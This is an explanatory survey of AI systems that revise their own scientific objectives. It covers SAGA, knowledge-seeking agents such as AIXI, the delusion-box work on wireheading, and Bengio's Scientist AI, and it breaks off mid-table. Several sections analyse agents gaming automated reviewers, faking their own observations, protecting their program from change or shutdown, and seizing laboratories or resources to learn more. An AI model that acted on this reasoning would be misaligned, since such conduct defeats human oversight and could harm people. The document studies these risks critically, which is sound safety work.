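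Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but argue that an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, where other people try to replicate a result, rivals look for mistakes, and a researcher who gets things wrong may lose her reputation. Peer review is only one of these checks. Selective reporting was also common long before AI systems could write papers, which shows what happens when human scientists make publication the target.

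A program also has far more chances than a human scientist to benefit from a reviewer's mistakes. A scientist might submit three papers a year and lose months to each rejection, while a program can submit hundreds of drafts to an automated reviewer overnight and keep the one that scores highest. A reviewer that is a useful guide for the scientist could therefore still be a poor objective for the program. Using the score only to discard weak papers, and paying for an independent replication of the rest, would reduce the problem, though replication would cost far more than another review.

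## SAGA: a system that rewrites its own objectives

When a system exploits its score, a person usually has to notice the problem and write a better score. SAGA, the Scientific Autonomous Goal-evolving Agent, is an attempt to automate this. It designs molecules, proteins, materials and chemical processes, and it revises its objectives between rounds of design. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* argues that scientists already do this by hand when they look at what an optimiser has produced, see what is wrong with it and change the score.

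### Two loops

The user describes a goal in ordinary language and can add background, starting objectives and starting candidates. In the inner loop, an optimiser searches for candidates that score well under the current objectives. By default, a language model proposes new candidates by combining good ones, and the program keeps the best. The user can substitute another search method.

Language-model agents run the outer loop. A planner proposes objectives and can give each one a weight. An implementer turns each objective into code. It reuses an existing scoring function if one fits, and otherwise looks up a method online, writes a program and tests it. If it finds no reliable way to compute an objective, the planner must propose another. After the optimiser has run, an analyser compares the scores with those from earlier rounds, examines the candidates and reports faults that the current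 objectives miss. The planner uses this report to choose the next objectives, unless the analyser decides to end the run.

The objectives SAGA writes can be cruder than their names suggest. In an antibiotic task, it wrote a score for metabolic stability, meant to show whether the body would break a molecule down too quickly. The score starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for each primary amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, 0.18 for each phenol and 0.10 for certain carbonyl groups. A molecule with two primary amines and a phenol therefore scores 0.52. Experts later judged the score correct, but it only subtracts points for suspect chemical groups, and no one has measured how fast these molecules break down.

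### Three rounds of nanobody design

Nanobodies are small fragments derived from the antibodies of camels and their relatives. In one task, SAGA had to design nanobodies that bind PD-L1, a protein that many tumours use to evade the immune system. No program predicts such binding reliably, so designers use many imperfect indicators. SAGA started with eleven, including the confidence of a structure-prediction program and the number of hydrogen bonds between the nanobody and PD-L1.

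In a run without human feedback, the first 100 designs had a mean binding confidence of 0.41, on a scale where 0.7 counts as high. Their sequences also had many features that make a protein hard to manufacture, and some designs formed no salt bridges (attractions between opposite charges) with the target. The analyser attributed these problems to the weights, because two heavily weighted objectives both rewarded the structure program's confidence. The planner cut the weight of one of them from 3 to 1, raised the weight on manufacturing problems from 2 to 3, and doubled the weights on salt bridges and contact area. It also added objectives for how well the two surfaces fit together and how little the target site has changed in evolution.

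In the second round, the manufacturing score improved from 168 to 153 (lower is better). Designs gained an average of 0.4 salt bridges but lost an average of 0.3 hydrogen bonds, and their contact area shrank. Binding confidence, probably the indicator closest to the project's purpose, did not change. The planner then increased the weights on hydrogen bonds and contact area to reverse the losses from the first revision. It also added a penalty for buried atoms that lacked a bonding partner, and a count of contacts with the part of PD-L1 where its natural partner attaches. After the third round, the analyser reported that the interface was recovering.

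### Five fields of design

SAGA's developers tested it in five fields.

| Task | Examples of starting objectives | Examples of objectives SAGA added | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Activity, low toxicity, novelty | Drug-likeness, metabolic stability | Laboratory tests |
| Nanobodies | Binding confidence, hydrogen bonds | Surface fit | Laboratory tests |
| DNA sequences that switch genes on in liver cells only | Predicted activity in three cell types | Liver-specific motifs, stability | Independent prediction models |
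| Superhard materials | Two measures of stiffness | Hardness, brittleness, stability | Quantum-mechanical calculations |
| Separation of butanol and water | Purity | Complexity, material efficiency | Simplified process simulation |

Several experiments compared SAGA with its own optimiser running on the starting objectives alone. For antibiotics, the optimiser alone raised predicted activity but sacrificed drug-likeness. In the separation task, the baseline was a reinforcement-learning program rewarded only for purity. Its designs achieved the purity but included equipment that did nothing for the separation, because the reward did not penalise waste. SAGA's designs scored better on cost and kept purity high. In the DNA task, SAGA beat every rival system by at least 48% on predicted specificity to liver cells.

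The DNA comparison is less impressive than it looks, because SAGA's written brief had mentioned all four properties on which the researchers graded the sequences: specificity, motifs, diversity and stability. The planner only had to turn these hints into code. The superhard materials task was a better test of whether SAGA can think of objectives itself. The printed goal was only to find superhard materials for ultra-precision cutting tools, and the brief called for common, well-defined properties. From this, SAGA proposed hardness, brittleness and thermodynamic stability, which were three of the five properties on which the researchers graded the results. The other two were its starting objectives.

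The clearest evidence that SAGA's objectives help comes from giving them to other programs. REINVENT4, an established molecule generator, produced better antibiotic candidates with them than with the starting objectives, and a DNA design program also improved on several measures. The search method stayed the same in each case, so the objectives must have caused the improvement. Repeated revision seems to matter less, since objectives proposed after the first iteration brought no obvious improvement in the antibiotic task.

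The laboratory results are modest. Of 28 potential antibiotics, four reduced the growth of *E. coli* by more than 80%, at a high dose and when combined with a second compound that makes the bacterium's outer membrane leaky. Only one of the four had low toxicity to human cells at its effective dose, and it was structurally unlike known antibiotics. The researchers tested compounds from suppliers that were similar to SAGA's designs, not the designs themselves. They scored these compounds again, and experts chose which to test from those that passed.

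Three of 24 nanobodies bound PD-L1. SAGA's combined score distinguished them from the other 21 (p = 0.03), which no single indicator did. This is the most direct sign that a revised objective can match experimental results better than the individual indicators it combines, but it depends on only three binders. The researchers did not report laboratory tests of designs made with the starting objectives, so neither experiment shows that revising the objectives produced better molecules.

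### What people still decide

SAGA has three levels of autonomy. In co-pilot mode, scientists can change both the analyser's report and the planner's objectives. In semi-pilot mode they comment only on the report, and in autopilot mode they do not intervene during the run.

In the co-pilot run of the nanobody task, a scientist saw that the structure program gave low-confidence predictions for the loops that bind the target, and required the longest loop to form a helix. In the next round all 100 designs had the helix, so this objective no longer separated good designs from bad ones. None of the objectives measured whether the helix touched the right part of PD-L1, so the scientist had to ask for that next. In the semi-pilot run, a person asked only for higher confidence in the loop's predicted structure, and the planner came up with the helix requirement.

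In autopilot mode, people still write the goal and the brief, choose the optimiser and decide what kind of thing to design. The nanobody brief also named eight objectives that the planner could not drop. SAGA cannot start from a disease and decide whether to look for a small molecule or a nanobody, a limitation its developers acknowledge. It automates part of what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem by turning a purpose that people supply into a function to optimise.

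### What judges a revised objective

SAGA needs a standard to judge whether a new objective is better than the one it replaces, and that standard is a higher objective. If SAGA can revise the higher objective too, it needs a further standard to judge that revision, and so on without end. A system that could rewrite every standard could succeed by adopting an objective it had already met.

SAGA ends this regress with a fixed goal. The planner and analyser receive the same goal and brief in every round, which discourages the system from drifting towards an easier problem. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* calls this goal and brief a "persistent scientific charter". But the goal is text, and a language model must judge whether a score serves it. For example, a "safe" antibiotic could mean one that spares two kinds of human cell in a dish, or one that patients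 can take for a month without harm.

Even a more technical word like "stability" leaves room for disagreement. The researchers measured the stability of DNA sequences by the share of letters that were G or C, and counted a higher share as better. In one run, SAGA's own stability objective penalised any departure from a share of 45%. A sequence with 60% would score better than one with 45% by the researchers' measure and worse by SAGA's. The brief mentioned only the "stability of DNA sequences", which doesn't settle which measure is right.

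A physical test is another place to stop. Bacteria either grow or they don't, however anyone interprets the goal, and researchers can rank competing scores by how well they predict the result. The nanobody experiment did this on a small scale. But a laboratory test is also a proxy, because a nanobody that binds PD-L1 in an instrument may do nothing for a patient. Laboratory tests are also slow. SAGA's tests came after the design work, and its developers describe the next step as feeding laboratory results back into the loop.

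The regress can also end with a person, who, unlike a fixed text or a growth test, may realise on seeing the results that she asked for the wrong thing. Her judgement is only useful if she examines the candidates, however, and in the published extract from a semi-pilot DNA run, the person's response to each set of objectives is "Looks good". Human judgement ends the regress in practice, because a person can give reasons and answer for the choice, although logically the regress continues, since one can still ask why she wants what she wants.

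### One score for everything

Another approach is to include everything that matters in a single objective from the start. Li describes the value of a scientific action as a combination of improvements in prediction, causal identification, explanation and novelty, together with cost and risk. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

value = w₁ × prediction + w₂ × causal identification + w₃ × explanation + w₄ × novelty − w₅ × cost − w₆ × risk.

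In the factory where operators put fresh catalyst into the hottest vessels, an engineer could record more routine batches, which would improve forecasts for that factory. Or she could heat a vessel containing old catalyst, which would help show whether heat causes the faster reactions. Suppose she scores both experiments from 0 to 1 on each term.

| Term | Record routine batches | Heat a vessel with old catalyst |
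|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Causal identification | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Explanation | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Novelty | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Cost | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Risk | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If every weight is 1, routine batches are worth 0.7 and the heating experiment is worth 1.1. The ranking reverses if the weight on prediction rises above 1.8. At a weight of 3, for example, routine batches are worth 2.3 and the heating experiment 1.7. Raising only the weight on cost above about 2.3 would also put the routine batches first. Only the weights differ between these cases, and the formula doesn't determine which weights are right.

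The scores are no easier to justify than the weights. Nobody has a unit for measuring explanation, and rescaling its score has the same effect as changing its weight. Adding expected information gain as a seventh term would count some benefits twice, since an experiment that narrows the hypotheses often improves forecasts too.

A weighted sum also lets a strength offset a fatal weakness. A drug candidate that scores 0.9 for activity and 0.1 for safety has the same average as one that scores 0.5 for both. In the antibiotic task, SAGA multiplied the scores instead, which would give these two candidates 0.09 and 0.25. In the materials tasks, it used a Pareto front, which discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A Pareto front needs no weights, but it would keep both of the engineer's experiments, so she would still have to choose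 between them.

### A fixed target can leave the search in the wrong place

The regress does not arise if people set a measurable target that the system cannot change. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, gave such a target to two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Each had to find the equation behind noisy data, choosing two new measurements in each of 12 rounds. The equation described a smooth curve with a narrow peak, which covered 7% of one input's range and was missing from the starting data.

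Cang scored the final equation on 4,096 test points withheld from the models. The equation passed if its error was no more than 1.05 times the measurement noise. Even the exact smooth curve without the peak had an error of at least 3.9, so a model could not pass without finding the peak.

The target was hard to cheat, but it gave the models no guidance on where to measure. Random measurements would have hit the peak region in 82% of trials. Sonnet measured there in 19 of 32 trials and solved seven, while GPT-6.1-Sol measured there in one trial and solved none. GPT-6.1-Sol tended to measure where its best equations differed. These equations were all smooth curves that matched across the gap, and the largest difference between them was typically smaller than the noise in a single measurement. Both models also chose whole numbers about four-fifths of the time, and neither measured inside any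 of the nine peak regions that lay between whole numbers.

Finding the right form for the equation was a smaller obstacle. In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet measured three or more positions in the peak region in ten trials, and it found the equation in all ten. Cang recommends spreading early measurements across wide gaps and then concentrating on anything unexpected. The starting data missed the peak by design, so the results do not show how often real research starts with data that miss such a feature. But SAGA could have a similar blind spot, because its analyser examines candidates the optimiser has already produced. If the optimiser never explores some kind of molecule, the analyser has little basis for proposing an objective that would lead to it.

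### Which ideas deserve work

Scientists must also decide which questions to work on, usually before there is much evidence for any answer. Philosophers call an idea pursuitworthy if it is worth working on, whether or not it is likely to be true. Suppose one hypothesis has a 5% chance of leading to a result worth 100, and another has a 60% chance of leading to a result worth 5. If we subtract 1 for the effort of testing each, the expected net values are 4 and 2, so the first is the better one to pursue even though it is less likely to succeed. The calculation is easy, but someone must first decide what the results are worth.

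In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi distinguishes execution, in which a system works towards a goal that people have set, from agenda-setting, in which it helps choose the goal. SAGA falls between the two. Khosrowi focuses on systems that predict discoveries or recommend research, and asks what standards and values they apply.

One standard for judging research ideas is how interesting experts find them. SciMuse, built by Gu and Krenn, used a language model to suggest research ideas, and more than 100 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,400 of them. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. Gu and Krenn then trained programs to predict these ratings, so that a system could rank new ideas without asking experts. A system that optimised for these predictions would favour what senior scientists already find interesting, and an interesting idea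 can still be wrong or of little use.

Other systems predict which concepts researchers will combine next, or which new combinations will attract many citations. They learn from published papers, which leave out ideas that researchers dropped or funders rejected. Khosrowi points out that scientists may benefit more from hearing about a promising idea that nobody is likely to pursue than about one that somebody will probably pursue anyway. Sourati and Evans built a system that can look for these neglected ideas by considering who has worked on what and with whom.

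A system's recommendations can also change the research it is supposed to predict, an effect philosophers call performativity. Suppose a system forecasts that a topic will be highly cited, and funders then pay for more work on it. More researchers will publish on the topic and cite one another, so the forecast will come true even if a neglected topic would have led to better discoveries. The system would look very accurate, and training it on the new papers would push it further towards that topic.

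Nobody can tell from past papers what researchers would have found if they had ignored the advice. A funder could get some evidence by following the recommendations for a randomly chosen part of its budget and comparing the results with those from the rest. It would still need to decide what counts as a good result, and might have to wait years to see one. Khosrowi notes that it is unclear whether scientists will adopt these systems, so there is still time to set up such comparisons before the recommendations influence most of a field.

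## Agents whose only goal is knowledge

SAGA starts from a purpose that people give it. Some theorists have instead studied agents whose only purpose is to learn about their world. Such agents would keep choosing questions for as long as they ran. So far they exist only as mathematics and small simulations.

The theory starts from AIXI, an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that receives AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards. It considers every such program, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward. No computer could do this exactly, but theorists use AIXI to work out what an agent with a given objective would do if it were not limited by computing power or a short list of hypotheses.

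AIXI explores too little. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, explains that AIXI eventually judges its current behaviour good enough and stops looking for something better, because it expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, removed the reward. His agent needs no teacher, and its goal is to explore its entire world optimally.

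### Entropy or information

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the two main kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent chooses the plan whose observations, up to a set date, have the highest entropy, so it seeks the observations it can least predict. An information-seeking agent chooses the plan with the highest expected information gain about which program is the true world. This is Lindley's measure applied to every computable hypothesis at once, and it excludes the noise that the entropy-seeking agent's objective includes. In a deterministic world, each hypothesis predicts exactly one observation for each action, so there is no noise and the two agents have the same objective.

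Suppose both agents can toss a coin that they know to be fair. The entropy-seeker is rewarded with 1 bit for every toss, indefinitely, while the information-seeker receives nothing because it has nothing to learn. If the agents don't know the coin's bias, and consider every value from 0 to 1 equally probable, the first toss still has an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy of a toss when the bias is known is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, so the information-seeker expects to gain the difference, about 0.28 bits.

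| Toss | Entropy-seeker earns | Information-seeker expects |
|---|---|---|
| Any toss of a coin known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| First toss, unknown bias | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Second toss, unknown bias | 0.92 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Next toss after 50 heads in 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |

A run of 100 tosses of the unknown coin has about 75 bits of entropy. Only 2.7 of those bits are information about the coin's bias, and the other 72 are noise.

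### What the theorems guarantee

Leike and Hutter report that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable worlds. This means that, given unlimited time, each agent comes to behave as well as possible by its own objective.

In worlds that contain chance, the entropy-seeker has no such guarantee. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed the information-seeker for these worlds in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. They prove that it avoids actions leading to traps it could never escape, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. The farm program that never tried its fertiliser in dry soil failed at this kind of prediction because it had ruled out any effect there before it began, whereas the information-seeker keeps every computable possibility open.

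These guarantees hold only if the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and they don't limit how long learning may take. An agent that predicts correctly may still not settle on a single theory. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation made before then can refute. Nobody can run the agent exactly, either. Leike and Hutter prove that a program could get as close to optimal behaviour as anyone wished if it computed for long enough, but its users would never know when it was close enough.

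Exploration can also be dangerous for the explorer. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied reward-seeking agents that are certain to find the best behaviour in any computable world. Under an assumption about what the true world is like, all such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, because they must eventually try everything. The information-seeker has a reason to be more careful, because a trap would end its learning. But presumably it can only avoid traps that its experience and prior give it some reason to expect.

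An agent can also seek information as a means to reward. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp maximises reward most of the time, but explores for a while when the expected information gain rises above a threshold. The threshold falls towards zero over the agent's life, so even small uncertainties eventually prompt it to explore. Leike and Hutter note that, unlike AIXI, BayesExp earns reward that approaches the best possible on average.

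### Hooked on noise

Aslanides wrote AIXIjs, a set of browser demonstrations, to compare these agents. The agents have short lists of hypotheses, plan six steps ahead, and move through a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. In the demonstration "Hooked on noise", a tile beside the starting square shows a random symbol at every step, drawn from an alphabet so large that each symbol is less probable than anything else an agent expects to see. The entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch the tile, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze as usual.

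In another experiment, the only random element was a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and measured how much of the reachable maze it visited. He used two entropy-seekers, one that received minus the probability it had given to each observation and one that received minus the logarithm of that probability. He also varied what the agents assumed about the maze.

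| Agent | Assumes exactly one dispenser | Judges each tile separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeker | 77% | 99% |
| Entropy-seeker, probability | 66% | 87% |
| Entropy-seeker, logarithm | 66% | 73% |

Agents that assumed there was exactly one dispenser had nothing left to learn once they found it. The entropy-seekers then stayed at the dispenser to watch its irregular payouts, while the information-seeker wandered at random, which accounts for at least part of its lead in that column. When the information-seeker instead judged each tile separately, finding one dispenser revealed nothing about the other tiles, so it kept exploring. How much an information-seeker explores therefore depends heavily on what its hypotheses leave uncertain.

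The exact figures may be unreliable. Aslanides blamed the low score of the logarithmic version on his planner, which works badly when the reward has no upper limit. The entropy-seekers also collected more reward than an agent designed to maximise reward. He could not explain this, and considered a bug in the planner possible but implausible.

### The delusion box

A capable agent might also tamper with its own instruments. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau represent this with a delusion box, an imaginary device between an agent and the rest of the world. The agent can program the box to leave its observations unchanged or replace them. Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI and give mostly informal arguments about what each would do.

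The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when the probability it gives to the box's existence exceeds

1 / (2 − r).

For r = 0.5, this is two-thirds. The argument assumes that the agent values the reward signal itself. A robot chemist that valued only the amount of product it believed to be in the flask would gain nothing from a reading it knew to be false.

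The goal-seeking agent succeeds once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to succeed early. It will fake those observations if faking takes fewer steps. If faking takes three steps and real success takes ten, the agent will use the delusion box to fake them even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only slightly above 1 in 128. This relies on the unstated assumption that the designers defined the goal in terms of observations. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating success from the agent's model of the world instead. This needs an accurate model, but Hibbard answers that an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. His answer is less reassuring for a research system, which starts without an accurate model and has to find one.

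The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It therefore programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and stops looking at the world. The agent can do this only if it controls the observations on which it is scored. People could prevent this by choosing the test cases themselves and keeping the cases and the scoring out of the agent's reach.

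The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose it considers 1,000 worlds equally likely, 100 of which contain a delusion box. By experimenting with the box, it can establish that it lives in one of those 100. To rule out the other 99, it has to observe the world directly rather than through the box. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that it will not use the box consistently.

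Ring and Orseau make this last argument for an idealised agent that already knows which world is real, and only expect the learning agent to behave similarly. They also assume that the world is deterministic and that the box runs a program the agent wrote, so its output cannot surprise the agent. Their knowledge-seeker seeks entropy, so in a world with real randomness it could delude itself without any box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau accepted this, saying that the agent might stare at a detuned television for ever and that one could well call this self-delusion.

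The information-seeker avoids that fault because it learns nothing from static. This still assumes that the box can alter what the agent observes but not its record of which hypotheses are still possible. An agent that could edit that record might delete all the hypotheses but one and count the result as knowledge.

### Staying intact

Ring and Orseau then put the agent's own program inside the world, where something might change it. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box now receives the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival. They argue this for a simple case, in which the only possible change turns the agent into a passive program that always reports zero.

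The prediction-seeker is in a worse position, because it would have to observe the world to notice threats, and observing leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, because otherwise it could no longer choose its actions intelligently. But staying intact doesn't by itself produce knowledge, so it continues to explore, though more cautiously.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers specified. Behaving as specified doesn't make the agent safe for anyone else, though.

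### More control allows more experiments

Suppose an information-seeking agent can run any of ten experiments, and taking over a second laboratory would add ten more. The best of the 20 experiments is at least as informative as the best of the original ten. The agent therefore has a reason to take over the laboratory unless it could learn more by using the time or materials elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to acquiring computers, energy and money, and to preventing anyone from switching the agent off.

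Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already argued, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, that reinforcement learning gives an agent a similar incentive to gain power, so that it can interfere with how it receives its reward. An information-seeking agent has no reward signal to seize, but it can still use power to get more information.

The agent's objective also doesn't protect the things it studies. Suppose watching a lake would provide 10 bits of information about how lakes work, and poisoning it would provide 12. The agent would poison the lake. It would have a reason to wait only if it could learn more from the living lake before the date on which its objective is assessed. The information left to gain from the lake would also shrink, as it did with the coin, whose next toss was worth only 0.007 bits after 100 tosses. Once the agent understood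 the lake, it would value the lake only as a source of material for other experiments.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the stronger claim, in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, that curiosity leads directly to power-seeking, even when power brings no extra reward. Their argument uses empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens afterwards. An agent has 2 bits of empowerment in a corridor with four doors to different rooms, and none in a locked cell where its actions make no difference.

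They study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns partly by predicting its own actions. They add a term for how far the agent's behaviour is from optimal, and show that the same term appears in a standard approximation to empowerment:

approximate empowerment = true empowerment − distance from optimal behaviour.

As the agent learns, the distance shrinks to zero and the approximation rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that such an agent maximises empowerment. They warn that the concern applies even to an AI scientist that seeks truth purely out of curiosity.

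The derivation supports only the weaker conclusion that the approximation starts below the true value and learning closes the gap. It doesn't show that the agent moves to places where its true empowerment is higher.

Hayashi and Takahashi also treat the pursuit of empowerment as a form of curiosity, although empowerment and learning do not always go together. Someone with a four-button machine who knows exactly what each button does has 2 bits of empowerment and nothing to learn. An astronomer watching a supernova learns a great deal but has no control over it. The paper reports no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power. The second laboratory's argument is more convincing because it treats control only as a means to knowledge and needs no special theory.

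### Would a curious AI value people?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would help make an AI safe. When he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a world with people is much more interesting than one without them. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies.

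Musk is right that a curious agent would lose something if humanity died out. People keep inventing things, so they would probably remain informative for much longer than a coin would. But an information-seeker would compare keeping people alive with every other use of the same land and energy. It might learn nearly as much from a few thousand people as from eight billion. It might also learn more about human societies by causing a famine in one country and comparing that country with its neighbours than by leaving them all alone. Alexander's reply applies to both cases, because an agent's interest in people doesn't protect them from its experiments.

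An entropy-seeking agent would be no safer. In Aslanides's maze, it preferred random symbols to everything else it could have explored. A machine that produces random symbols needs far fewer resources than a civilisation, so the agent would have little reason to preserve a civilisation.

Designers could add human welfare to the objective. The agent would then have a goal besides knowledge, and the designers would have to decide how much harm to people, if any, a bit of information could justify.

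## Scientist AI: a proposal for a research system without goals of its own

An agent that acts in order to learn can benefit from seizing a second laboratory or poisoning a lake. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped develop deep learning, wants to build a machine that learns about the world without preferring any outcome in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this machine Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and people or separate computer programs would decide what to do with the estimates. Bengio is developing it at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal.

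### Averaging over theories

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down.

Suppose a chemical plant wants to know whether a batch of double the usual size will overheat. Theory A takes 20 bits to state and theory B takes 23, so A starts out eight times as probable. The plant's records are four times as probable under B, which leaves A with a probability of 2/3 and B with 1/3. If A puts the chance of overheating at 1% and B puts it at 40%, the answer is

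2/3 × 0.01 + 1/3 × 0.40 ≈ 0.14.

A system that kept only the more probable theory would have answered 1%. Bengio and colleagues consider this overconfidence a safety hazard and point out that ordinary training can leave a system with only one explanation when several fit equally well.

No computer could list every theory, so both parts would be neural networks that approximate the sum. The inference machine would learn mostly from cases that the world model simulates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing it well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from the rules.

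Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) arrange the parts differently in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A network called the Predictor assigns all the probabilities, and another called the Explainer suggests which unobserved facts the Predictor should consider.

### Claims and facts

Most of the data would be text. A network that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate the people who wrote it, including their goals and their lies. The 2026 design therefore turns most sources into records of who stated what. If three blogs claim that a supplement prevents colds, the dataset records three claims. It records only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts.

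The Explainer must then include "the supplement prevents colds" among the possible causes of the three posts. It can also include other possible causes, such as payments from the manufacturer. The Predictor gives each a probability, so a user can ask how likely the claim is to be true instead of what a person would write about it.

### Matching the posterior

Write P for the posterior and Q for the Predictor's answers. The training objective J measures how far Q is from P, and Bengio and colleagues require that

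J(P) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q.

The Predictor therefore does best in training only by answering every question with the posterior probability, which the prior and the dataset fix in advance. If the evidence supports a 14% chance that the batch will overheat, 14% is the right answer even if the batch does overheat. A Predictor that could keep the batch cool would gain nothing by doing so.

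A further requirement bans any training signal that depends on what happens when people use the answers, whether in the objective, the rule for adjusting the network or the choice among saved versions. The Predictor may learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, but developers may not keep a version because they liked the consequences of its answers. If its training meets these requirements, the Predictor has no reason to make its future observations predictable, unlike the prediction-seeking agent with the delusion box, whose score depended on those observations.

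In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI risks escaping human control only if it has intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to stating probabilities, and tries to prevent goals from forming.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Accuracy alone would not stop a forecaster from steering events. The 2026 paper describes a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A forecaster who published 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above 10 would drive it towards 10 without ever making an inaccurate forecast.

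Rewarding a good track record would encourage forecasters to steer outcomes with their forecasts. A forecaster who always publishes 50% has an average logarithmic score of −0.69. One who publishes 75% or 25% scores −0.56, because her forecast has made the outcome more predictable. Even a proper scoring rule can't prevent this when the forecast affects the outcome. Developers are therefore not allowed to choose between versions of the Predictor by how well they forecast after release, though many would consider that the natural test.

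Bengio and colleagues also want training to treat two futures alike if the prior gives no reason to distinguish them. Up and down are mirror images in the example, so a Predictor that respects the symmetry must lean equally far in opposite directions at 3 and −3. This rules out a forecaster that steers towards 10, which leans up at both, but not one that steers towards 0, which leans down at 3 and up at −3. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also concede that the requirement is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

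A real forecast can have several values that would all prove right. If a bank's depositors trust the Predictor, a published 5% chance of failure might keep them calm, while a published 90% might start a run. The Predictor's job is to estimate the chance of failure after each possible announcement. A program around it, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(failure, if q is published).

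If several forecasts would be accurate once published, the scaffold must choose among them by written criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted harm. Sometimes no forecast would be accurate. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance from 80% to 20%. The scaffold can then only pick the forecast with the smallest error, which is 50%. That is 30 percentage points too high.

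The 2025 paper suggests instead asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. The answer then doesn't depend on how people react to it, but it may be wrong for the real world, where people have read it.

These replies deal with the Predictor's incentive to influence events, but its forecasts will still influence events. Someone has to decide what to tell the bank's depositors, and they need a goal to decide by, such as preventing a run.

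### What more computation would improve

More computation should bring the Predictor's answers closer to the posterior, because developers could train it on more simulated cases. Bengio and colleagues hope that greater scale would therefore make Scientist AI safer, whereas they think current AI systems tend to become more deceptive with more training. But more computation would not improve the posterior. The answer for the chemical plant would stay at 14% until someone collected new data, and that answer could still mislead if the prior or the data were poor.

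The 2026 paper proves that enough training can make overconfidence in the Predictor arbitrarily rare. Here, overconfidence means that the Predictor assigns a probability above 95% to something the posterior puts below 90%. However, the proof assumes the hard part, which is that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior for nearly all the questions people will ask.

Finding the theories is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues compare it to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The network may give too little weight to a theory it has never generated, however well that theory would explain the data. The hypothesis space in principle includes any causal model that a program can express, and the 2026 argument relies on the assumption that a correct one is among them. But if the network never finds it, the Predictor could still be as confident and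 wrong as the program that never tried its fertiliser in dry soil. Supplying every theory scientists have already proposed would help but would not guarantee that the right one was included.

### Where goals return

A system that only answers questions can still help choose experiments. The Predictor can estimate all the probabilities needed to calculate an experiment's expected information gain. The 2025 paper therefore argues that scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take whatever actions earn reward.

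Suppose the chemical plant can run one of three experiments to find out which theory is right.

| Experiment | Chance of a high reading or overheating under A | Under B | Expected information gain | Chance of an overheated batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat test on a small sample | 10% | 90% | 0.48 bits | None |
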